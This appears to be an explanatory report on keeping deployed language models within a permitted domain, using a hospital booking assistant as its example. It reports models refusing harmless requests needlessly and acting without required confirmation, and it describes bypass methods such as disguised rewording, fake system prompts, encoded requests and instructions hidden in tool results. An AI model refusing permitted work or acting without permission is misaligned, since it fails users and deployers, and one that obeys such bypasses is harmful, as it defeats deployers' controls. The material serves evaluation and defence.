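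Training may encourage models to guess rather than abstain. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess can never score worse than "I don't know". In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give abstention a reward c between 0 and 1, so that attempting an answer has a higher expected reward only if its chance of success is above c. This change can backfire. In a maze with an easy safe exit, a small network trained with c at 0.3 or higher soon took the exit every time. It then hardly ever sampled the route to the goal, so training could rarely reinforce that route.

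Arora and colleagues fixed this by maximising (1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)) instead. The first term falls without limit as success becomes rare, which keeps pushing the model to try. On AIME mathematics problems, their most cautious setting, c = 0.8, cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. The cautious model therefore answered at most 27% of the problems and got at most two thirds of those right. That is much better than guessing, but below the 80% that c = 0.8 might suggest. The language models tested had at most 4 billion weights.

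Developers' choices also seem to affect how readily large models give wrong answers. *Relay-Bench* (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 chains of difficult problems with no reward for abstaining. Claude gave the fewest final answers, and only one was wrong. Some of its missing answers were unrelated to doubt, however, as it refused every encoded problem in one group, apparently because of security safeguards. No model gave up on a chain after failing to solve one of its problems.

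### Acting, asking and refusing

An agent can also ask the user for clarification. If a patient with two appointments writes "cancel my appointment", the assistant should ask which one. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) had a model decide whether to carry out each action an agent proposed, ask the user or refuse. The tests covered nine kinds of office software, including a password manager and a medical records system. The researchers also trained a small model, Safety Sentry, to make these decisions, and excluded the email service Mailu from its training.

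In the table, over-asking is the share of actions that the model asked about even though they needed no confirmation. Under-asking is the share that the model took without asking even though they needed confirmation.

| Model | Main test: accuracy | Over-asking | Under-asking | Mailu: accuracy | Over-asking | Under-asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 76.3% | 30.9% | 7.7% |
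| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% | 80.8% | 11.5% | 20.5% |
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 85.4% | 16.5% | 7.7% |

On Mailu, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were within five points of each other in accuracy but made opposite errors. GPT-5.5 would more often have asked needless questions, while Claude would more often have acted without the permission it needed. The size of the difference is uncertain because the two models do not seem to have been scored on the same cases. GPT-5.5's over-asking rate of 30.93% corresponds to 30 of 97 actions, but no whole number out of 97 gives Claude's rate of 11.54%.

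GPT-5.5 also switched from asking too little on the main test to asking too much on Mailu. This shows that a deployer can't infer from one service whether a model will ask too much or too little on another. It isn't evidence that GPT-5.5 detected unfamiliar software and became careful, because neither of the large models had special training on any of the services, so Mailu was new only to Safety Sentry.

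Safety Sentry uses an adjustable threshold to decide whether to act or ask. Unless refusal is the most probable decision, it computes P(act) / (P(act) + P(ask)) and acts if the result is at least the threshold. The threshold that best balanced wrongly acting against over-asking was 0.78 for the password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system, so even services in the same office needed different settings. With a single threshold of 0.68, over-asking tripled on Mailu. The closed models' interfaces did not provide the probabilities this method needs.

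### How far a deployer can use the signal

A model's confidence partly predicts whether it is wrong, but none of these tests shows that it reliably indicates when a task is unfamiliar. Low confidence can come from a hard problem, a vague request or an unfamiliar one, and a model can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar task that looks familiar. For example, a command in the hospital's private query language might look like standard database code but cancel a whole day's appointments, and the model's confidence might not drop.

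Confidence is still useful for sorting work. A hospital could send the least confident tenth of bookings to a clerk if it had checked on its own requests that these contained more errors than the rest. When the requests changed, it would have to repeat the check on new examples with known answers. If correct answers still tended to have higher confidence than wrong ones, a new threshold might be enough. If most answers were wrong at every level of confidence, as on the most unfamiliar financial text, the assistant would need new information or training, or the clerk would have to handle those requests.

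For actions that are hard to undo, the hospital can also set limits that don't depend on the model's confidence. The booking software could keep the old slot until the new one is booked, and require the patient to confirm the name and date before any cancellation. An overconfident assistant could still propose the wrong cancellation, but the patient would have a chance to stop it.

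## Restricting a model to a domain with a system prompt

A program can easily check whether a patient has confirmed a cancellation, but it is harder to check whether a message is about appointments, because patients can phrase the same request in many ways. Deployers therefore tend to describe the permitted domain in the system prompt and rely on the model to judge each request. The prompt takes little effort to write and can be changed in minutes, but how well it works varies greatly between models.

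### The parts of a restriction prompt

A short restriction prompt for the hospital's assistant could read:

> You are the appointment assistant of Northfield Hospital. You are not a doctor or a nurse. You may book, move and cancel appointments, send reminders, give directions to the clinics and tell patients which documents to bring. You may not give medical advice, explain test results, write code or answer general knowledge questions, even if a patient presents the question as part of a booking. If a request is outside your job, reply: "I can only help with appointments. For anything else, please call the front desk." If the same message also asks about an appointment, help with that part. For example, if a patient wants to move a Tuesday appointment to Thursday, look for free slots on Thursday. If a patient wants a Python script, use the reply above.

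The opening gives the assistant's role. This helps the model judge requests that neither list mentions, such as "Is there parking near the eye clinic?" (Whether a role also makes answers more accurate is a separate question.)

The list of allowed requests prevents needless refusals, since a model told only to book, move and cancel appointments might decline to give directions. The list of forbidden requests covers things that patients are likely to ask for and the model would otherwise provide. The ban on writing code is limited to code "for patients" because the assistant still has to write bookings in the hospital's private query language.

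The fallback reply tells patients where to go instead, and its fixed wording lets the hospital's software count refusals. The examples show the model how to apply the rules, but a model may follow them too closely and refuse only requests that resemble the Python one.

### An instruction, not a software rule

Booking software can require confirmation before every cancellation, however the patient words the message, but a system prompt cannot guarantee that the model will follow an instruction. The model computes the probability of each reply from both the system prompt and the patient's message. The prompt can make the fallback reply very likely when a patient asks for a Python script, but rewording the request can change that probability. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes how a model can internally give too much weight to the user's request, which then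 overrides the deployer's instruction.

Developers train models to rank the deployer's instructions above the user's. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the intended result precisely. Start with the set of all possible replies, B₀, and go through the roles from the highest authority to the lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of role i, then

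Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

If a patient asks for replies in Spanish, the assistant should discuss the booking in Spanish, because some replies satisfy both the hospital and the patient. If the patient asks for a Python script, no reply satisfies both, so the assistant should ignore the patient's instruction. If the assistant applied the formula literally, a patient who asked for a script and a new appointment in one message would get neither. The hospital therefore uses its prompt to instruct the assistant to help with the appointment part.

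The formula describes how a model should behave, but the model has to be trained to behave that way. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on user messages that another model had written to make it break a higher-ranking instruction. A small program checked each reply and gave a reward if it followed that instruction. The instructions were simple, such as to include a certain word, so that a failure would reflect the model's priorities and not its ability. Training raised GPT-5-Mini's score on a separate test of conflicts between deployers and users from 83% to 95%. People paid to make the model break its instructions succeeded 36.2% of the time before training and 11.7% afterwards.

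A model can also earn this reward by refusing anything that looks suspicious. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues added harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones and counted refusing them as a failure. A version trained without these requests resisted conflicting instructions slightly better (95.7% against 94.1%), but it scored worse on tests of needless refusal (83.1% against 95.0%) and on helpfulness in safety tests (61.3% against 77.3%).

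The kinds of conflict in the training data also matter. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA lacked cases in which the system prompt and the user ask for entirely different tasks. Off-topic requests often create this kind of conflict, as when the hospital wants an appointment handled and the user wants a script. The researchers built 9,544 artificial cases in which the system prompt and the user's message each tell the model to transform the other's text. They measured resistance as performance with a conflict divided by performance without one. Training on the new cases raised this ratio by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B, both small models. When the researchers combined the new cases with existing training data, the ratio sometimes passed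 100%, meaning that a model performed better with a conflict than without one. They regard this as a sign of excessive defensiveness. They did not test attacks tailored to the newly trained models.

### What a system prompt changes inside the model

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how much different system prompts change a model's internal activity. They gave 17 open models, with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, the same 100 questions under 20 system prompts. For each layer of the network, they compared the activity with and without the prompt using a measure called centred kernel alignment:

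CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖).

X and Y are tables of the layer's activity in the two conditions, with one row per token and each column shifted so that its average is zero. The bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tables match apart from rotation and overall scale, and it falls as the relations between tokens change. The researchers counted a layer as changed if its average CKA was below 0.95.

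Across the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona changed 50% of layers on average, and prompts about the format of the answer changed 45%. Safety prompts, such as an instruction to refuse requests about hacking, changed only 7%, about the same as near-empty prompts such as "You are an AI" (5%). A simple classifier could still identify the category of prompt from any layer, with 98% accuracy on average. Usama and Chang conclude that safety instructions have only a shallow effect on models' processing, even though models detect them, and that this explains why users can bypass them.

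Usama and Chang did not test restriction prompts, although their finding would be worrying for the hospital if it applied to such prompts. Their "domain" prompts assign a specialism, such as cardiology or French cooking, but do not forbid anything. The safety prompts are a closer match, but the 100 questions were general ones about facts, reasoning and writing, so the model probably had little to refuse. An instruction to refuse requests about hacking should hardly affect a model's answer to a geography question. A fairer test would use questions that the prompt tells the model to refuse.

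Usama and Chang cite earlier evidence that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's internal activity, so even a slight shift along that direction might change whether the model refuses. Deployers therefore learn more from testing how models behave under restriction prompts than from measuring internal changes.

### OffTopicEval

The most direct test of restriction prompts is OffTopicEval. For each of its 21 assistants, Lei and colleagues collected 50 questions that GPT-5 drafted and three people unanimously judged to be in scope. They also gave every assistant the same 3,351 out-of-scope exam questions, once directly and once reworded by a language model to look like part of that assistant's job without changing the answer. They checked only whether the assistant answered or refused.

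A small model screened each exam question for relevance to only one randomly chosen assistant, but all 21 assistants received it, so a few questions may have been close to another assistant's job.

If A is the acceptance rate and R is the average of the two refusal rates, the score is their harmonic mean, 2AR / (A + R). Qwen-3 235B, for example, accepted 99.05% of in-scope questions and refused 99.32% of direct and 28.70% of reworded out-of-scope questions. Its average refusal rate was (99.32 + 28.70) / 2 = 64.01%, so its score was

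2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77.

The harmonic mean is low if either rate is low. A model that refused every question, or answered every question, would score 0. A model that accepted every in-scope question and refused every direct out-of-scope question, but no reworded ones, would score 66.7.

The table shows results for the English questions, as percentages.

| Model | In scope, accepted | Direct, refused | Reworded, refused | Score |
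|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Mistral 24B (open) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 | 79.9 |
| Qwen-3 235B (open) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (open) | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 | 73.3 |
| Phi-4 (open) | 95.1 | 83.7 | 27.8 | 70.3 |
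| Gemma-3 27B (open) | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 | 63.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3 70B (open) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |

Most models could recognise a plain off-topic question, and scores differed mainly because of the reworded questions. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at least 95% of the reworded questions, while most of the open models refused fewer than 40%. But Lei and colleagues found a further rewording that made GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model answer a coding question, so a determined user may still get past a model that scores 97.

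Users who disguise their questions also get worse answers. Five open models were 12 to 14 points less accurate on questions reworded for a banking assistant than on the originals.

The score can be misleading for a particular deployment because it gives equal weight to accepting and refusing, and to direct and reworded questions. Suppose that of 1,000 messages to the hospital, 950 are in scope, 45 are plainly off topic and 5 are off topic but disguised. At the rates in the table, Mistral 24B would make about 256 mistakes, nearly all of them refusals of legitimate requests. Qwen-3 235B would make about 13, although it has the lower score. The hospital should therefore weight the three rates by its own traffic.

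Lei and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese and Hindi. All 12 open models in their main comparison refused more reworded questions in Hindi than in English, and Qwen-3 235B's refusal rate rose from 29% to 62%. Several also accepted fewer in-scope questions. Mistral 24B accepted only 49% of them in Hindi, so part of the apparent improvement comes from more frequent refusal overall.

### Models from 2026

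*OffTopicEval* (Lei et al., 2026) tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and no scores for newer models seem to be public. The nearest evidence comes from *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), which tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between instructions. One category covers restrictions on topics and opinions, such as bans on discussing competitors. Models obeyed these restrictions 93.8% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 reached 97.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97.7%, while Qwen-3 235B had the lowest rate, 72.6%, of the 12 models the paper reports in detail.

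These figures suggest that the strongest models of early 2026 keep to a topic well. However, they are not comparable with the OffTopicEval scores, because IH-Benchmark includes some indirect requests for forbidden content but no exam questions disguised as part of the assistant's job.

When an assistant uses tools, the text they return can also contain conflicting instructions. Models resisted conflicting instructions from users 84.6% of the time on average, but resisted those in tool results only 69.6% of the time. For Grok 4.20, the rates were 92.7% and 61.2%. The hospital's assistant might therefore refuse a patient's off-topic request but follow the same request if it appeared in a note attached to a booking.

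### Which parts of the prompt matter

Lei and colleagues also tested how much each part of a restriction prompt contributes. Their prompts have eight parts: an opening description, the primary role, allowed behaviour, forbidden behaviour, a warning about attempts to override the rules, a fallback reply, examples and a summary. They added these one at a time, in that order, and tested five open models at each step.

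With only the opening description, Llama-3.3 70B refused 18% of direct questions. Adding the role and the list of allowed behaviour made almost no difference, but the list of forbidden behaviour raised the rate to 33%. The warning raised it to 73% and the fallback reply to 85%. The rate then fell to 81% with the examples and 71% with the summary. Mistral 24B's refusal rate on reworded questions rose similarly, from 31% to 72% with the warning and 84% with the fallback reply. Over the whole sequence, however, the share of in-scope questions it accepted fell from 91% to 72%.

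The order never changed, so the drop at the end could be due to the prompt's length rather than the examples. The results suggest that the clause about questions presented "as part of a booking" may help the hospital more than a longer list of forbidden topics. They also suggest that the hospital should test the prompt with and without examples.

McCauley and colleagues found a similar benefit from explicit warnings. When the system prompt only stated a restriction, models complied with it 78.3% of the time. Adding clauses that told them to ignore attempts to override it raised this to 93.2%. A third version also prescribed the exact wording of the refusal, and compliance fell to 85.0%. DeepSeek V3.1's compliance fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. Part of this drop may be harmless, because a model failed the third version if it refused in its own words. A hospital that counts refusals by searching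 for its fallback reply could also miss refusals that are worded differently.

### One lapse and the effect of reasoning

A single off-topic answer can lead to more, because it stays in the context and the model may treat it as an example to follow. Lei and colleagues tested this on one human resources assistant. They began each conversation with a reworded out-of-scope question that the model was likely to answer, then asked another out-of-scope question.

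| Model | Direct, refused normally | After a lapse | Reworded, refused normally | After a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 53.0% | 68.9% | 2.8% |
| Phi-4 | 87.6% | 58.7% | 66.7% | 8.3% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 99.9% | 80.6% | 94.9% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 97.7% | 99.1% | 74.2% | 23.3% |
| Mistral 24B | 99.9% | 99.3% | 92.9% | 29.2% |

All five models became much worse at refusing reworded questions, but only three became much worse at refusing direct ones. The human resources helper was also unusually good at refusing before the change. As that helper, Llama normally refused 69% of reworded questions, compared with 4% across all 21 assistants. Its refusal rate as most of the other assistants was already too low to fall much.

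Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. Lei and colleagues compared seven sizes of Qwen-3 with and without written reasoning. Five scored lower with it, including the 32B model, which fell from 71.6 to 34.2. The other two improved: the 4B model rose from 50.9 to 78.7, and the 30B model rose from 65.1 to 88.6, the highest score of any open model in the study.

Lei and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes models more likely to justify accepting a disguised question. This doesn't explain the two exceptions, both separately released "Thinking" versions that the researchers compared with ordinary versions of the same size. They list only one version of each of the five models that got worse, so the difference may lie in how Qwen's developers trained the separate versions. Deployers cannot assume that turning reasoning on will help or hurt, so they have to test both settings.

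### Reminder prompts

A long user message separates the system prompt from the reply, and its content may distract the model from the deployer's instructions. Lei and colleagues tried two reminders that the software adds after the user's message. The first, *Q-ground*, tells the model to reduce the request to its simplest form. The second, *P-ground*, tells the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. The table gives rates for the English questions with no reminder and with each reminder.

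| Model | In scope, accepted: none | Q-ground | P-ground | Reworded, refused: none | Q-ground | P-ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% | 91% | 98% | 4% | 37% | 85% |
| Qwen-3 30B | 85% | 89% | 86% | 24% | 73% | 97% |
| Mistral 24B | 73% | 76% | 80% | 76% | 89% | 99% |
| Phi-4 | 95% | 91% | 84% | 28% | 75% | 80% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 74% | 93% | 37% | 18% | 19% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 98% | 63% | 75% | 73% |
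| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 97% | 82% | 57% | 37% | 71% | 94% |

For Llama, adding a reminder of one or two sentences turned a nearly useless restriction into a fairly good one, with almost no drop in the acceptance rate for legitimate requests. For Gemma-3 27B, the same reminder halved that rate, from 74% to 37%, so a hospital that used it would turn away nearly two thirds of its legitimate requests. The effect on acceptance also depends on the language. With P-ground, Mistral's acceptance rate rose slightly in English but fell from 75% to 30% in Chinese and from 67% to 19% in Hindi.

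It isn't clear why the reminders work. Both also made the model state, before answering, whether it would respond, which could account for some of the improvement. The instruction to forget the text above might explain some of the needless refusals, since a model that took it literally would also disregard the patient's request.

OpenAI's researchers tried a similar method, which repeats the higher-ranking instruction after the user's message. Guo and colleagues report that it made the original GPT-5-Mini more resistant to conflicting instructions but slightly reduced its general ability. After the model received extra training on such conflicts, additions of this kind helped less and had greater drawbacks, and some made the model worse. Reminders therefore seem most useful for models not well trained to rank instructions. Further training or a separate classifier can restrict such a model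 more firmly.

### Borderline requests

Suppose a patient writes, "I'd like to see a cardiologist next week. I've had chest pain since this morning." The request is in scope, and booking a slot for next Tuesday would follow the assistant's instructions. But chest pain can be a sign of a heart attack, so the patient might need an ambulance. The fallback reply wouldn't get the patient help either, and a diagnosis would break the rule against medical advice. The assistant should tell the patient to call the emergency number now and deal with the booking afterwards.

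The short prompt at the start of this section does not cover this case. It needs another line, such as "If a patient mentions symptoms that could be an emergency, first tell them to call the emergency number, whatever else they asked for."

Lei and colleagues include a similar line in the prompt for MediScheduler, their appointment assistant, telling it to direct people in an emergency to 911 or their local emergency number. But the prompt also requires one exact fallback phrase for every restricted request, and that phrase mentions only appointments. One of the prompt's own examples breaks this rule. When a patient asks about antibiotics, the assistant declines in different words and offers to book a visit. It is therefore unclear which instruction takes precedence, and following the wrong one in an emergency could be dangerous.

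OffTopicEval contains few borderline requests, so it can't measure how well models handle them. Its in-scope questions are those that all three annotators considered in scope, and its out-of-scope questions come from exams. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier tests of organisations' chatbots, which check one policy at a time even though a real user's goal can involve several. The chest pain message involves the hospital's rules on bookings, medical advice and emergencies, and a model could pass a separate test of each rule and still respond to the message incorrectly.

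Less dramatic requests also fall between the lists:

| Request | Why it is borderline | An instruction that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "Do I need to fast before Thursday's blood test?" | It concerns an appointment, but the answer could be medical advice. | Give the clinic's written preparation instructions and add nothing. |
| "Which of these two doctors is better for migraines?" | Choosing a doctor is part of booking, but a recommendation requires medical judgement. | State each doctor's specialty without recommending either. |
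| "Can you write a note to my employer about my appointment?" | It is a writing task, but it is about a booking. | Confirm the date and time, and leave out the reason for the visit. |

A hospital can't write a line for every such request in advance, so it has to read real conversations and add lines as gaps appear. It should count needless refusals as well as off-topic answers. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines an unwarranted refusal as refusing, evading or unnecessarily avoiding a harmless request. By this definition, a vague reply to the question about fasting could count even if the assistant never said no. The paper also points out that a model can answer a request without being correct or helpful, so an acceptance rate would count the cardiology booking for next Tuesday as a success.

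### Whether every off-topic answer is a safety failure

Lei and colleagues use the term "operational safety" for the ability to accept in-scope requests and refuse out-of-scope ones. They argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has "fundamentally lost control". They think this failure matters because it suggests the model may break other rules too. If a hospital's assistant ignores a plain instruction to discuss only appointments, the hospital has little reason to trust it with subtler instructions about privacy or medical advice. The hospital also pays for the computation used in off-topic answers, and readers may take anything the assistant writes as the hospital's position.

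Their main example of what can go wrong, the Air Canada chatbot, does not fit this argument well, because answering questions about the airline's discounts was presumably part of its job. The chatbot would have passed a test that checked only whether it answered or refused, even though its answer was wrong.

OffTopicEval does not test whether off-topic answers predict more serious failures, but results from McCauley and colleagues offer indirect evidence. Nova 2 Lite obeyed restrictions on topics and opinions 97.9% of the time but restrictions on which tools it could use only 35.8% of the time, so staying on topic is little evidence that a model will follow other rules. Failing to stay on topic may be a more useful signal, though the evidence comes from only one model. Qwen-3 235B, which did poorly on topics, also scored between 41% and 75% on every other kind of restriction that deployers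 set.

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused only 8% of the direct off-topic questions but 78% of the disguised ones. This is evidence against the idea that a model that answers a harmless off-topic question has lost track of its instructions. If Haiku had lost track of them, it should have found the disguised questions harder to refuse. It may instead have treated the direct exam questions as harmless and the disguised ones as attempts at manipulation, although Lei and colleagues do not investigate this. The hospital would still want the model to refuse both kinds, but a model that makes exceptions for harmless questions poses a different risk from one that answers any disguised question.

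The score also doesn't reflect how much harm an answer could do, because exam questions on subjects from astronomy to clinical knowledge all count the same. A confident but wrong answer about a drug could injure a patient who trusts the hospital's website, whereas an off-topic answer about the planets would only be a minor embarrassment. It would make sense for the hospital to record both as errors but set a much stricter limit on medical answers than on answers about astronomy or Python.

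## Restricting a model by classifiers, training and certified bounds

With a system prompt, the same model decides whether a request is in scope and writes the answer. A deployer can instead use a second program to make that decision, or train the model to refuse out-of-scope requests. The deployer can also test each finished answer with a method that provably limits the answer's probability, whatever the user types. Both the training and the test need more access to the model than a hospital that rents one may have.

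### A separate check on requests and answers

OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* documents a ready-made check. The deployer describes the permitted topics in a few sentences, picks a language model to do the checking and sets a confidence threshold. The example is an online shop's customer support, with GPT-5 as the checker and a threshold of 0.7. At the hospital, the check would work as follows:

1. A patient sends a message.
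2. The hospital's software passes the message and the description of the scope to the checking model.
3. The checking model returns a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1.
4. If the verdict is "off topic" with a confidence of at least 0.7, the software sends the fallback reply, and the assistant never receives the message.
5. Otherwise, the assistant answers as usual.

In the documentation's sample result, the text is not flagged although the confidence (0.85) is above the threshold. The confidence therefore seems to apply to the verdict, whether or not the text is flagged. Software that used only the confidence would block on-topic messages.

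Step 4 is ordinary code, so a patient cannot persuade the assistant to skip it. But the checking model is still a language model reading the patient's text, so a cleverly disguised request could mislead it too. It also needs enough context, because a message like "What about the one after that?" is normal in the middle of a booking but looks unrelated to appointments by itself.

The hospital could run a similar check on the assistant's answers. Someone can disguise a request for a Python script as part of a booking, but the answer will still contain the script. Checking answers takes more computation and time, because the assistant has to write each one first and the patient has to wait for the check to finish.

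Adding a check reduces off-topic answers but increases needless refusals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant refuses 60% of disguised requests and the check catches 80%. If their errors are independent, 8% of disguised requests get through. But if the assistant wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate requests and the check wrongly blocks 3%, together they block about 5% of patients' legitimate requests. In practice the errors will probably overlap, since a disguise that works on one language model may work on another.

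### Six methods compared

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways to make a model answer some kinds of task and refuse all others. The researchers drew most of their tasks from a public collection and grouped them into categories such as summarising, sentiment analysis (judging whether a review is positive) and working out the result of a described procedure. By default, each experiment used 2,048 examples of tasks to accept and 2,048 of tasks to refuse. The researchers tested the model on new examples from the same categories and on categories absent from the training examples.

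- **System prompt.** Two sentences name the permitted tasks and tell the model to answer everything else with "I cannot answer that." The other five methods also use this prompt.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model trains on correct answers to the accepted tasks and on the refusal sentence for the others.
- **Preference training.** The model trains on pairs of replies. For an accepted task, the correct answer is the preferred reply and the refusal is the rejected one. For a refused task, the order is reversed. The method is called direct preference optimisation.
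- **Probe.** A small network reads the model's internal activity, averaged over the words of the request at every layer, and decides whether to accept. The model's own weights stay fixed.
- **Circuit breakers.** Training disrupts the model's internal activity on refused tasks, so that it cannot produce a coherent answer.
- **Fine-tuning followed by circuit breakers.** The model goes through both kinds of training in that order.

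*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breakers, a training method designed to interrupt harmful outputs. Let r be the model's internal activity on a request before training and r′ its activity afterwards. For accepted tasks, training minimises ‖r − r′‖², which keeps the activity close to what it was. For refused tasks, it minimises max(0, cos(r, r′)), where the cosine is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. This pushes r′ towards having no component in the direction of r, the activity that used to produce an answer.

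A model trained this way responds with nonsense instead of a polite refusal. When asked to write a letter to its younger self, one such model repeated "words" and "TV" over and over. A hospital using such a model would need software to recognise this output and replace it with the fallback reply.

The table shows results for Mistral 7B in two experiments. In the first, the model had to accept six categories of language task and was trained to refuse two, mathematics problems and described procedures. The second swapped the two groups. In both, the unseen tasks were question answering and a mixed set of general requests, such as asking for a recipe.

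| Method | Two refused categories: allowed tasks refused | Unseen tasks refused | Six refused categories: allowed tasks refused | Unseen tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |

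Every method except the system prompt refused at least 95% of new examples from the categories it had trained on, so the methods differed mainly on unseen tasks. In the first experiment, fine-tuning refused 28% of these, compared with 42% for the system prompt alone. Fine-tuning had apparently taught the model to refuse mathematics and procedures rather than everything outside the permitted list. It was still the best method for the permitted tasks, because it also trained the model to do them. It raised the average task score from 0.25 with the prompt alone to 0.46, while circuit breakers left it at 0.25.

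These averages cover only two unseen categories, and the results differ widely between them. The permitted tasks in the first experiment included summaries and stories, so some of the general requests may have resembled them.

### How varied the refused examples are

Yunis and colleagues also varied the number of refused categories while keeping the accepted task the same. With few categories, circuit breakers were better than fine-tuning at refusing unseen tasks. With more categories, fine-tuning improved greatly and circuit breakers tended to get worse, perhaps because it is hard to shift the model's activity away from its old direction for many different tasks at once. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning is best when the refused examples are varied, and that circuit breakers are better otherwise.

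If every refused example is a mathematics problem, "refuse mathematics" and "refuse everything except appointments" fit the training data equally well, and fine-tuning may teach the model either rule. Adding poems, recipes and legal questions to the refused examples makes "refuse mathematics" fit less well. The hospital can collect such examples easily, since almost any text that isn't about appointments will do.

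This conclusion is less certain, however, because the clearest evidence comes from one narrow task, sentiment analysis. In the second experiment in the table, a model fine-tuned to refuse six categories still answered almost half of the unseen tasks, while circuit breakers and the probe let through fewer than a tenth. Six categories may be too few, but a deployer can't tell in advance how many are enough.

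A restricted model must also refuse requests that closely resemble the permitted ones. In the extended version of the paper, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) trained a model to accept one kind of summary, such as news summaries, and refuse all other requests. Most methods managed this when the refused examples included other kinds of summary. When the examples didn't include them, circuit breakers and the probe usually did best. The hospital's refused examples should therefore include questions about test results and medication, which most resemble its permitted requests, as well as poems.

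Circuit breakers were much harder to set up than fine-tuning. Results depended on which layers the training targeted, and small changes in the number of training steps could change performance greatly. The researchers therefore recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless the refused examples lack variety. Most methods needed little data, sometimes as few as 128 examples.

### Attempts to get around the restriction

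The extended version also tests the methods against users who try to bypass them. Some attacks put a false system prompt in the user's message or add a solved example of a forbidden task. Others begin with a permitted request and then make a forbidden one. In the most elaborate attack, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target model's replies.

The system prompt and fine-tuning held up poorly. Circuit breakers, alone or after fine-tuning, and the probe resisted best, though the probe also tended to refuse permitted tasks. Yunis and colleagues write that none of the methods is "even close to perfect". Requests encoded in base-64, which writes text as letters and digits, seemed to get past every method, but this was partly an artefact, since the replies were mostly stock phrases such as "Hello world!" or invalid code.

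The difference may arise because fine-tuning and preference training changed the model's internal activity only near the end of the prompt, whereas circuit breakers changed it throughout. An attacker who alters the end of the prompt might therefore undo the effects of fine-tuning and preference training more easily, although the researchers did not test this explanation directly.

The study used only small models that are now old. The main three, Mistral 7B, Granite 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, have seven or eight billion weights and date from 2024 or earlier. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues obtained similar results when they tried to restrict two even smaller Llama models to science and technology questions. Prompts were fragile, while simple probes distinguished these questions from others with over 90% accuracy at the best layers. They acknowledge that their experiment was small.

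The finding that system prompts are inadequate may not hold for current models. The prompts in the comparison were two sentences long and lacked the kind of warning that helped models in OffTopicEval. The strongest models there refused nearly all disguised questions with a prompt alone. The ranking of the training methods may also have changed. A hospital that rents a closed model could use a probe or circuit breakers only if the provider offered them.

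### A proved limit on each answer

All these methods depend on tests against known attacks, and someone may find a new one. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proposes a *certificate*, a proved upper limit on the probability of an unwanted output, whatever the input. Its method, VALID, adds a *guide model*, a small language model trained only on text from the permitted domain. The guide model computes how probable the finished answer would be as in-domain text, without using the user's prompt.

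Let L(y|x) be the probability that the main model gives answer y to prompt x, G(y) the guide's probability for y, and N the number of tokens in y. The deployer chooses a threshold k and a maximum number of tries T. VALID then works as follows:

1. The main model drafts an answer y.
2. The software sends the answer if L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) G(y).
3. Otherwise it discards the draft and asks for another.
4. After T discarded drafts, it declines to answer.

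The proof takes a few lines. On any one try, the chance that the model drafts y is L(y|x). If y fails the test for this prompt, the user never receives it, so its probability is 0. If y passes, then L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) G(y), because that is the condition for passing. Over T tries, the chances add up to at most

T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The prompt x does not appear in this expression, so the limit holds for every prompt, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

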